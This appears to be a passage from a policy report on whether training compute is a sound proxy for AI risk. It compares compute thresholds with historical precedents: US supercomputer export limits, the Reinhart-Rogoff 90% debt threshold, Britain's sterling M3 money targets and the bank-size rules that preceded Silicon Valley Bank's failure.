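Participants in the public consultation had similar views. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted it combined with other thresholds. Three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed using them.

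Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Heim and Koessler also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the survey's designers drew on partners who were drafting papers on thresholds, including Heim and Koessler's. The answers are also dated, because the first reasoning models appeared the month the survey opened and few respondents could have considered how much they would weaken the link between pretraining compute and capability.

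### From faster compute to growing danger

Even if training compute grows fivefold a year, danger may not. Danger would grow that fast only if capability grew in proportion to compute, but scores on the capabilities index have risen by adding points rather than multiplying. Danger would also have to grow in proportion to capability, with the number of attackers, their targets' defences and the safeguards all unchanged.

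Danger can't keep pace with compute for long through higher success rates alone, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If 1% of attempted attacks succeed this year and that rate grows fivefold a year, it reaches 5% next year and 25% the year after, and the next increase would take it to 125%. Once the rate reaches its limit, harm can grow only if there are more attempts or each success does more damage, and a compute trend measures neither.

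Danger can also grow faster than compute. In the 20-step task described earlier, raising a model's reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raised its success rate from 12% to 82%, nearly sevenfold. A developer could also publish an existing model's weights and give thousands more people access overnight, without any new training.

A related claim is that danger will arrive by a certain date. To get a date from a compute trend, a forecaster needs to know how much compute produces the dangerous ability, and no one has established this for any such ability. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, having trained it with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster estimates that the dangerous ability would take between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP with the methods of that time. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's level would reach the lower figure around the end of 2025 and the higher one in late 2028. If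 training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the later date would be mid-2027 instead. The forecaster must also assume that someone with access to the model would want to cause harm and that defences would not be ready.

A forecast of this kind can still turn out roughly right. In July 2023, Amodei asked senators to plan for dangerous abilities within two to three years, and in June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". But the same company made the forecast and judged the result. Amodei's formula for the power of AI systems also did not specify the level at which a dangerous ability would appear, so his estimated date depended on judgement as well as on the growth rates. Anthropic had released the first Mythos-class model in April, but only to selected organisations, and it opened a model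 of the same class to the public in June, when it thought its safeguards were strong enough.

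## Supercomputer export controls, 1991 to 2006

From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a theoretical speed rating to decide which computers companies could export without a licence. The rating was a proxy for a machine's usefulness to a foreign military, much as training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities. The government first set the limit at 195 million operations a second and had raised it to 190 billion by 2002. In 2006 it replaced the rating with a different one.

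### What MTOPS counted

Officials called the rating Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) and expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It measured how fast a machine could work, so its nearest AI equivalent is a chip's FLOP per second.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, explained what went into a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP). CTP depended on the speed of the computer's processing elements, the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. It also counted operations other than floating-point ones, so it could rate a personal computer and a supercomputer on the same scale. Manufacturers calculated it from the hardware alone, regardless of the buyer's software or plans.

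Before 1991, the US government controlled machines by name. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, its main competitor in supercomputers, to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models. The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary. With a published formula, a company could work out for itself which rules applied to its machine. Porter's account of why officials turn to numbers fits this change.

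When the two governments adopted the 195 MTOPS limit in June 1991, the White House said that supercomputers mattered for developing nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush later added code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. Goodman and colleagues reduced the case for controls to three premises: some important military tasks require very fast computers, some hostile countries are able to carry out those tasks, and the computers can be kept from them. The policy also assumed that a single number could measure how useful a machine was for all these tasks.

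### How the limit rose

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New agreement with Japan, after industry complaints |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Review of technology and security needs |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Advances in computing |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Faster mass-market chips expected within months |
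| January 2001 | 85,000 | Wide availability, including linked personal computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Faster servers expected within months |

The first two limits in the table defined a supercomputer. Most foreign buyers of supercomputers had to accept security conditions, which could include 24-hour surveillance. From 1996, the table gives the limits for countries such as China and Russia. It omits an increase in July 1999. The limit doubled about every 13 months on average from 1991 to 2002.

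Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, soon reached the first limit, and the rules began to treat their makers as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's machines exceeded it. That September his administration proposed raising the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. According to the news report *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, industry lobbyists had sought exactly that level in six weeks of meetings with officials. Negotiations with Japan reduced the proposed limit to 1,500.

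The January 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Iraq were in the fourth and could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 countries in the third tier, for which the performance limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that the number of computer export licences the government issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

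Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 machines illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another department involved objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president also had to justify each increase in the limit in a report to Congress covering foreign supply, every potential military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security.

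The notification level also rose, to 12,500 MTOPS and then, in February 2001, to 28,000. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, 15 to 20 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. The industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, and the president set the new limit slightly above that rating.

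Throughout the period, chips would improve until ordinary products approached the limit, manufacturers would complain that they were losing sales, and the government would raise the limit above the next generation of products. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them.

### Matching computers to military tasks

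Goodman and colleagues tried to give the government a better way to set the export limit. They looked for a lower bound, the speed of the fastest computer that the government could not realistically keep from hostile countries, and an upper bound, the lowest speed needed for important military tasks still out of those countries' reach. A sensible limit would lie between these bounds. If the lower bound rose above the speed needed for every important military task, there would be no reason to have a limit.

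For the lower bound, they considered a machine's unit sales, size, price and sales channels, and how easily buyers could upgrade it. They assumed a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. This put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound came from interviews with managers of military programs, who were asked for the smallest computer that would do each job. One group of research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks began at about 10,000. The required speed could vary widely within a single task, such as weather forecasting. A global forecast at 120-kilometre resolution could run on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, while a detailed military forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000.

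Two of the original reasons for the controls had already weakened, because a country could design a working nuclear weapon or do a good deal of code-breaking with widely available computers. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the basic versions of these tasks could no longer justify the limit. They also found that the computing speed needed for a given task tended to fall as programmers found better methods, an early example of what AI researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

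The 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers matched officials' analysis, since very few military tasks needed speeds between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers did not match it, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that limit.

GAO found two serious gaps in the 1995 study. Goodman and colleagues had not backed up their claim that the government could not control machines at these speeds. They suggested, for instance, that a model became hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. They also had not assessed which hostile countries could use fast computers, although the government had asked them to. Goodman said the government did not collect enough data for that assessment.

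GAO cited evidence that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales and that the few foreign competitors faced similar controls at home. This addresses only part of the study's argument, because American computers could also reach hostile countries through resellers. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, later reported that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as predicted in the study.

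Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, their study from Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control, concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It was getting hard to find a vital task that a hostile country was likely to pursue and that depended on computers the government could still control.

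### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could link many computers that each fell below it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a later report with the same title, found that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Its examples of clusters included one at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO called the control system ineffective and said government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

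The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly it could exchange data with memory or other processors. These matter most in a cluster, so adding up the ratings of its computers can overstate its performance. In one test that Goodman and colleagues described, 16 workstations rated at about 40 MTOPS each, or 640 combined, ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of a single 500-MTOPS Cray processor. Networks had improved a good deal by 2000, but some tasks still did not divide well among machines, and clusters took more work to run.

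GAO cited clusters both as a reason the export limit didn't work and as a reason not to raise it. In 2000 it said that clusters made the limit useless. In 2002, when the government was raising the limit, GAO objected that hostile countries had trouble building good clusters and could now buy a finished machine instead. Both points can be true because clusters suited some military tasks and not others, but a single limit could not account for this difference.

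The 2000 report may also have encouraged the next increase. One option on GAO's list was to raise the limit to the level clusters could reach. A month later the Clinton administration raised it from 28,000 to 85,000, a little above the fastest known clusters, and cited clustering as one reason. The Register (2001) reported that a GAO official then told a Senate committee that the administration had not properly considered how such increases affect national security.

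### Whether any increase followed new evidence about danger

No increase in the control threshold was based on a finding that fast computers had become less useful to hostile militaries. The 1996 increase came closest, because Goodman and colleagues had studied how much computing power American military tasks required. But the Defense Department did not assess the threat from particular countries, and a former official said nobody had asked it to.

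The limit rose after each of two Energy Department reports, even though both gave new evidence of danger. The first, in June 1998, concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May. The second, in 2001, said that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), however, said that designing a warhead did not require computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

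The reports Congress required did little to change this. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, while the 1998 study the administration relied on listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

The January 2002 increase in the limit to 190,000 began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president's report named ten companies that would soon sell 32-processor servers near that speed, but by May only Unisys was making one. Defense officials told GAO that the number was based on the market and what could be controlled, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

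The State Department defended the decision by arguing that the government could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. This is a reasonable argument for raising a limit even if the danger has not changed, because a rule that cannot stop buyers protects nobody and costs exporters money. But it depends on evidence that buyers could get the computers elsewhere, and in 2002 that evidence was poor. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, still had a limit of 28,000, so American companies were freer to sell than their foreign rivals.

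Concern about danger had more influence on the 1998 notification rule, the main tightening of controls in the period. The rule followed sales to Chinese buyers and a Russian weapons laboratory.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. By then experts had agreed for about two years that the measure was out of date, and the government used it for almost four more. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). (The Bureau of Export Administration had changed its name in 2002.)

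The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second:

APP = sum over all processors of (peak speed × weight)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. Peak speed included only floating-point operations on long, high-precision numbers. Cheap chips had gained circuits that processed short numbers for sound and video, and counting operations on those numbers had made ordinary computers appear up to twice as capable of scientific work as they were.

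The limit was 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second. A vector computer reached it at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion, and a computer built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. The weights were based on test results and on how the two kinds of machine performed across a range of applications, so the new formula was a better guide than CTP to what buyers could do with a machine. But officials chose the limit partly to keep it above the speed of Chinese clusters. If one MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations a second, the new limit was about 13 times the old one for ordinary processors and four times the old one for vector machines.

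APP suited the scientific computing of its day, but AI developers now do much of their training with lower-precision numbers, which APP does not count. The United States uses a separate definition for its export controls on AI chips.

The bureau also had to convert smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations. For each one, it found a chip with the old rating, calculated its APP and rounded up. It acknowledged that one provision had kept a figure of 500 MTOPS because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit.

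### Comparison with AI training thresholds

| | Computer export limits | AI training thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations a machine can perform each second | Total operations used to train a model |
| What the line applies to | Each computer sold | Each model trained |
| Main consequence | A licence, which the government can refuse | Mostly reporting, testing and risk plans |
| Source of the figure | Manufacturer's hardware specifications | Developer's own records |
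| Common way around it | Linking computers that are below the limit | Better methods, distillation, longer reasoning |

A training threshold applies to a finished computation rather than a machine, which avoids the cluster problem. The total includes the operations of every chip, so a developer can't get under the threshold by spreading the work over more or slower chips. But the threshold doesn't cover what a developer does with its chips after training, whereas an export limit keeps the machine from the buyer whatever the intended use.

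Some proposals for international AI agreements would therefore limit both computing speed and total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four include numbers, and three of those four restrict both quantities. One would regulate training runs above 10^25 FLOP and clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP per second would take about 116 days to reach the training threshold.

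Cheaper hardware pushes AI models over a training threshold, as it pushed computers over the export limit, but it affects fewer companies. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands a month of the chips that prompted the August 2000 increase in the limit. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are so expensive that only a handful of large developers have a reason to lobby. These developers also have less to lose than the manufacturers did, since a reporting duty seldom costs them a sale.

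The argument from foreign supply is also somewhat weaker against the EU's AI Act. Under export controls, an American company that could not sell a computer to China might lose the sale to a Japanese competitor. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in Europe, so developers can't avoid it by training abroad. American developers can still argue that costly duties would help Chinese rivals, an argument similar to the one computer makers made to officials in 2001.

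Algorithmic progress affects both kinds of limit in the same way. A country that could do a weapons calculation at 4,000 MTOPS in 1995 could do it at least as well on the same machine in 2002, whatever the limit was by then. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this matters less for AI than it seems, because those with the most compute will keep the strongest models and can use them to build defences. On that view, regulators need to follow only the moving frontier. Export officials similarly aimed to keep American forces ahead. A rising limit is compatible with that aim, but it does not keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

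Checking compliance is difficult in both systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on compute figures reported by developers and have no independent technical way to check them. Export officials could at least calculate a computer's rating, but they struggled to find out what happened after a sale. Their inspections confirmed a machine's location but not its use, and by early 2002 more than 700 inspections in China were outstanding.

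Export officials had better evidence for setting a limit on computer speed than anyone has for setting one on AI training compute. The 1998 study listed military tasks with the speed of the computers that ran them, while no comparable list matches dangerous AI abilities to training compute. Pentagon and Commerce officials in 1998 could look up which of those tasks a computer under a limit of 28,000 MTOPS could run. The administration left most of the list out of its report to Congress and still raised the limit.

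## Debt, money supply and bank size as policy indicators

Economic policymakers have also used single figures as proxies for things that are harder to measure. In the early 2010s, many politicians believed that growth collapses once a country's public debt passes 90% of its output, but that claim came from a faulty calculation. Britain tried to bring down inflation by limiting the growth of its money supply, but the relationship between the two broke down. The United States used size to decide which banks to supervise most strictly, and in 2023 a bank below the threshold failed and frightened depositors at several others. Training compute is vulnerable to each kind of failure, though not equally.

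### Public debt and the 90% line

A country's debt ratio is its public debt divided by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. Governments borrowed heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, and economists wanted to know how the debt would affect growth. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) sorted data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups of years, with debt below 30% of GDP, from 30 to 60%, from 60 to 90%, and above 90%. Growth averaged roughly 3–4% a year in the lower three groups and −0.1% in the highest. They saw "no obvious link" between debt and growth until debt reached "a threshold of 90 percent".

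Only 96 of Reinhart and Rogoff's roughly 1,180 observations had debt above 90% of GDP. Median growth in that group was only about one percentage point lower than in the others, so the typical high-debt country was growing slowly but not shrinking. In *Debt and Growth Revisited* (August 2010), Reinhart and Rogoff described their results as "stylized facts" about a "contemporaneous link", meaning that high debt and low growth tend to occur together. But their original paper also referred to the "effect of debt on growth", which is a claim about cause.

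The finding reached politicians within weeks. Reinhart and Rogoff circulated a working paper in January 2010, and Reinhart testified to the Senate Budget Committee on 9 February. Later that month George Osborne, who became Britain's chancellor in May, used the 90% figure in a lecture on his economic plans. In April the NBER, which had issued the working paper, published a summary, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), stating that nations "typically see growth slow when their debt levels reach 90 percent" of GDP. This wording presented a comparison between groups as a sequence of events. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator, later described a private briefing in April 2011 at which the two economists urged about 40 senators to act soon. In February 2013 Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, used the figure to defend budget cuts in a letter to finance ministers.

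Paul Ryan, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, made the strongest claim in his 2013 budget plan, which the House passed. The plan referred to "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP "has a significant negative effect on economic growth". Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, point out that the only evidence the plan cited on how high debt affects growth was Reinhart and Rogoff's *Growth in a Time of Debt*.

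### How −0.1% became 2.2%

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the result and could not. His teachers at first assumed the mistake was his, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet, and he found several problems.

Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and average growth of 2.6% or more. A spreadsheet formula stopped five rows too early, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They had also averaged each country's growth first and then given every country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. Herndon and colleagues corrected the data, counted each year of each country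 equally, and found average growth of 2.2%. They then put the problems back, singly and together:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
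| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each problem has little effect on its own. The large fall comes from combining the missing years with the equal weights, and nearly all of it comes from New Zealand. With its other high-debt years missing, New Zealand contributed only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, miscopied as 7.9%. That one year counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. The other six countries left in the group had average growth rates of 2.9% (Greece), 2.4% (Ireland), 1.0% (Italy), 0.7% (Japan), 2.4% (the United Kingdom) and −2.0% (the United States). The seven figures add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives −0.1%. Without New Zealand the average would have been 1.2%.

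The spreadsheet error by itself lowered the average by only 0.3 points, though it became famous and the World Economic Forum's guide blames it for the −0.1% figure. The weighting mattered more, and it is open to reasonable disagreement. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not provide 19 times as much information as a single year, because growth in one year depends partly on growth the year before. They criticize Reinhart and Rogoff for never explaining their weighting.

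Reinhart and Rogoff replied in the New York Times that they had always relied on the median. In May 2013 they published corrections that put median growth at 2.5% above the debt threshold and 2.9% in the group just below it, which reduced the gap from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4. They acknowledged the spreadsheet error and, according to Herndon and colleagues, also acknowledged that there is no clear level of debt beyond which growth falls sharply.

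They could still point to other evidence. *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) had looked only at periods of at least five years with debt above 90% of GDP and found growth more than one percentage point lower than at other times. The Heritage Foundation's *Debt and Growth in a Time of Controversy* argued that the economists' work remained "fully intact", but admitted that they and their interpreters might have oversold it.

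That defence is right about the direction of the relationship. In the corrected data, average growth is 4.2% in the lowest debt group, a little over 3% in the middle two, and 2.2% in the highest. But the sharp drop at 90% disappears. When Herndon and colleagues split the highest group, growth was 2.4% for debt between 90% and 120% and 1.6% above that. Growth fell most steeply between almost no debt and about 30%, a range in which nobody was proposing a limit.

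None of these averages shows that debt causes slow growth. A recession raises the debt ratio because GDP and tax revenue fall while spending on benefits rises. Arindrajit Dube, an economist at the same university, found in the corrected data that a high debt ratio was more strongly linked to slow growth in the years before it than in the years after, as one would expect if slow growth were causing much of the debt.

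Discrediting the 90% threshold had little effect on policy. The Senate had already rejected Ryan's budget, Osborne kept to his plan, and the European Commission gave France and Spain more time to reduce their deficits mainly because their economies were weak. The EU even adopted budget rules in 2024 that require countries with debt above 90% of GDP to reduce the ratio by an average of at least one percentage point a year, twice the pace for those between 60% and 90%. The rules use 90% to sort countries, as a tax band sorts incomes, and do not depend on growth dropping suddenly at that level.

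A debt limit can push a country to reduce its debt even while the country is above it. Countries can meet the EU's older limit of 60% of GDP, a condition for joining the euro, if their debt is falling towards it quickly enough. Belgium's debt fell from above 130% of GDP in 1993 to under 90% by 2007, partly because its governments wanted to join the euro and stay in good standing. But the limit is a poor guide to safety. Reinhart and Rogoff noted that more than half of emerging countries' defaults on foreign debt since 1970 happened at debt levels within the limit.

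The 90% claim was a mistaken estimate, and published compute trends are vulnerable to the same kind of error. AlphaGo Zero was an unusual case that strongly influenced OpenAI's 2018 trend, as New Zealand did the debt estimate. The European threshold is partly vulnerable too, since officials apparently chose 10^25 FLOP to include GPT-4, whose compute Epoch AI could estimate only very roughly. An error in that estimate could make the threshold oddly high or low, but it can't put a model on the wrong side of it, because developers count their own operations.

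Compute estimates are harder to check in one respect. Herndon found the errors because Reinhart and Rogoff gave him their spreadsheet. Epoch AI's database is public, but OpenAI has not released the records that would show how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

### Sterling M3

In the 1970s several central banks began to limit the growth of the money supply to control inflation. The reasoning was based on the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the money supply. If velocity is steady, total spending grows as fast as money does, so slowing the growth of money also slows the growth of spending and eventually of prices. Early research at the Bank of England suggested that the relationship was quite stable, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018).

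Britain's chosen measure was sterling M3 (£M3), which consisted of notes and coins in circulation plus the sterling deposits that UK residents held in British banks. Hotson, who joined the Bank of England as a junior economist in 1978, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that officials had little faith in the statistics behind it. According to an internal note of 1977, there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for how much broad money people wanted to hold. The Labour chancellor, Denis Healey, had begun publishing targets in 1976 largely to calm the financial markets during a run on the pound. Hotson thinks the targets' main use was to hold down government spending.

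Margaret Thatcher's government made much larger claims for the measure. The UK Government's *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, published with the 1980 Budget, set out falling ranges for £M3 growth over the next four years and promised that control of the money supply would "over a period of years reduce the rate of inflation". The government might alter taxes, spending or interest rates if circumstances changed, but there would be "no question of departing from the money supply policy".

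| Year | Range planned in 1980 | Range in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | Missed |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | Missed |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | Met |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% | Met |
| 1984–85 | | 6–10% | Missed |
| 1985–86 | | 5–9% | Suspended in October 1985 |
| 1986–87 | | 11–15% | Missed |

The first year went worst. In December 1980 the chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, told the House of Commons that £M3 had grown by about 17% in nine months, an underlying rate of around 20% a year, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament. When a member asked whether he therefore expected 20% inflation in two years' time, Howe answered that one had to look at monetary growth over a long period. In the March 1981 Budget he kept £M3 as his target measure and set a range of 6–10%, but he measured growth from the level £M3 had reached in February, so the new target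 did not require him to reverse the previous year's overshoot (Hansard, 1981).

Inflation still fell, from a peak of 22% in May 1980 to 13% the following January and about 3% in late 1986. Interest rates had reached 17% in November 1979, and the pound had risen so far that British exporters became much less competitive. The economy was in a deep recession while £M3 indicated that money was too loose. Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared this to seeing frost on the ground when the garden thermometer reads warm, which leads you to conclude that the thermometer is broken. The government cut interest rates twice in 1980, although £M3 was still far above its target range and following the target strictly would have meant raising them.

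### Why the link broke

A table in Hansard (1988) shows velocity rising from 2.55 in 1974 to 3.75 in 1980, then falling by about 6% a year to 2.47 in 1987. If money grows by 10% while velocity falls by 6%, spending grows by only about 3%, whereas an official who assumed steady velocity would expect 10%.

Much of the change came from the government's own reforms. In October 1979 it abolished the controls on moving money abroad. Until then it had restrained bank lending with the corset, a scheme that penalised banks whose deposits grew too quickly. Once borrowers and banks could do business offshore, the corset was useless, and the government scrapped it in 1980. Lending that had gone around the banks came back onto their books and swelled £M3. The banks then moved into mortgages and competed for deposits by paying interest. *Financial change and broad money*, a 1986 lecture by the Bank of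 England's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, reported that accounts paying no interest or needing seven days' notice had made up 71% of the big London banks' deposits in 1980 and only 41% five years later. People and companies were holding bank deposits as savings, so a larger stock of money no longer meant that they were about to spend it.

Velocity had also fallen sharply after the government relaxed bank controls in 1971, and Hotson thinks this should have made him and his colleagues more wary. At the time, he writes, they had "a touching faith" in better statistical techniques.

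In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor added the interest rate on the new high-interest cheque accounts to his equation for £M3, which then forecast well for five years beyond the data he had fitted it to. So the link may have shifted for a reason that economists could measure, rather than disappeared. But this wouldn't have helped the officials who wrote the 1980 plan, since they would have had to predict how much interest banks would pay on accounts that few banks yet offered.

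### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, the Bank's adviser on monetary policy, had described the general problem five years before the Thatcher government's plan. Goodhart (2006) states that a pattern researchers have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

In his own account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Several countries had each chosen to target the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to incomes. By then many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the targeted measures. He meant the line as a joke based on "some limited empirical observation" and did not expect anyone to use it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version,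 that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, in 1997.

Goodhart gives two reasons why the law might hold. People subject to the control have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

Commentators soon treated £M3 as the standard case of Goodhart's law. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) called it the prime example, and joked that it would become "as good as gold" now that the new target range was too generous for anyone to take seriously. (Growth exceeded that range too.) The evidence fits the law only in part. Banks did find ways around the control known as the corset. The government also sold more bonds to the public than it needed to cover its borrowing, a practice called overfunding, which drained bank deposits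 and made £M3 look smaller without necessarily tightening credit. But the largest change, the banks' move into mortgages and interest-paying accounts, was a response to freer competition and would have happened without a £M3 target.

The target still did some good. Goodhart had argued in the 1970s that politicians nearly always want to delay a rise in interest rates, and that a published target would make delay harder. Healey's behaviour in October 1976 supports this. He overcame the prime minister's opposition and got rates raised to 15%, citing the need to regain control of the money supply. Hotson believes the system might have survived if the Conservatives had kept Labour's annual targets and explained the misses, as the Bank used to do, instead of announcing ranges for four years and inviting everyone to check the results against them.

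Ministers moved away from £M3 in steps. They added other measures of money in 1982, suspended the £M3 target in October 1985 and set no £M3 target in 1987. In a reply recorded by Hansard, the government explained that bringing £M3 back into its target range would have required a tighter policy than other indicators justified. Since the 1990s, British governments have set a target for inflation itself.

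Compute thresholds depend on a relationship that can break after officials start relying on it, and the £M3 case shows that this can happen without anyone cheating. Developers turned to reinforcement learning because it made better models, just as banks turned to mortgages because they were profitable, and the change weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. Researchers can add post-training compute to the total, as Taylor added an interest rate to his equation, but only after someone has invented the new method and others have noticed that it matters.

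Deliberate avoidance should be harder with compute than with money. A depositor can move savings from a bank to a building society without losing anything, but a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a worse model unless it has a better method. Developers also have little to gain from avoidance while most laws require only reports and risk plans, though they would gain more if crossing a threshold meant waiting for a licence.

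### Bank size and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the rest of the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used size as a proxy for how much harm a failure would do, and required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when depositors withdraw their money. The companies also had to undergo stress tests and write plans for their own orderly closure.

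Regional banks objected that the $50 billion line put them in the same class as JPMorgan Chase, which was about 40 times the size of the smallest firms covered. The Act allowed the Federal Reserve to vary the standards, but critics had a reasonable point about the measure. In 2017 the Office of Financial Research, a body inside the Treasury, concluded that size alone was not enough to identify the banks that matter most to the system. Barney Frank, one of the legislators the Act is named after, also came to think $50 billion was too low.

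Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, had a more direct interest. In 2015, when the company had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the threshold, he asked a Senate committee to raise it and argued that banks like his did not pose a systemic risk.

Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets in May 2018. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to firms above $100 billion. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories based on size and other indicators, including cross-border business and reliance on short-term funding from financial markets. Silicon Valley Bank's parent fell into the category with the lightest rules.

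Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and it tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the old $50 billion threshold for stricter regulation and about $40 billion below the new $250 billion threshold.

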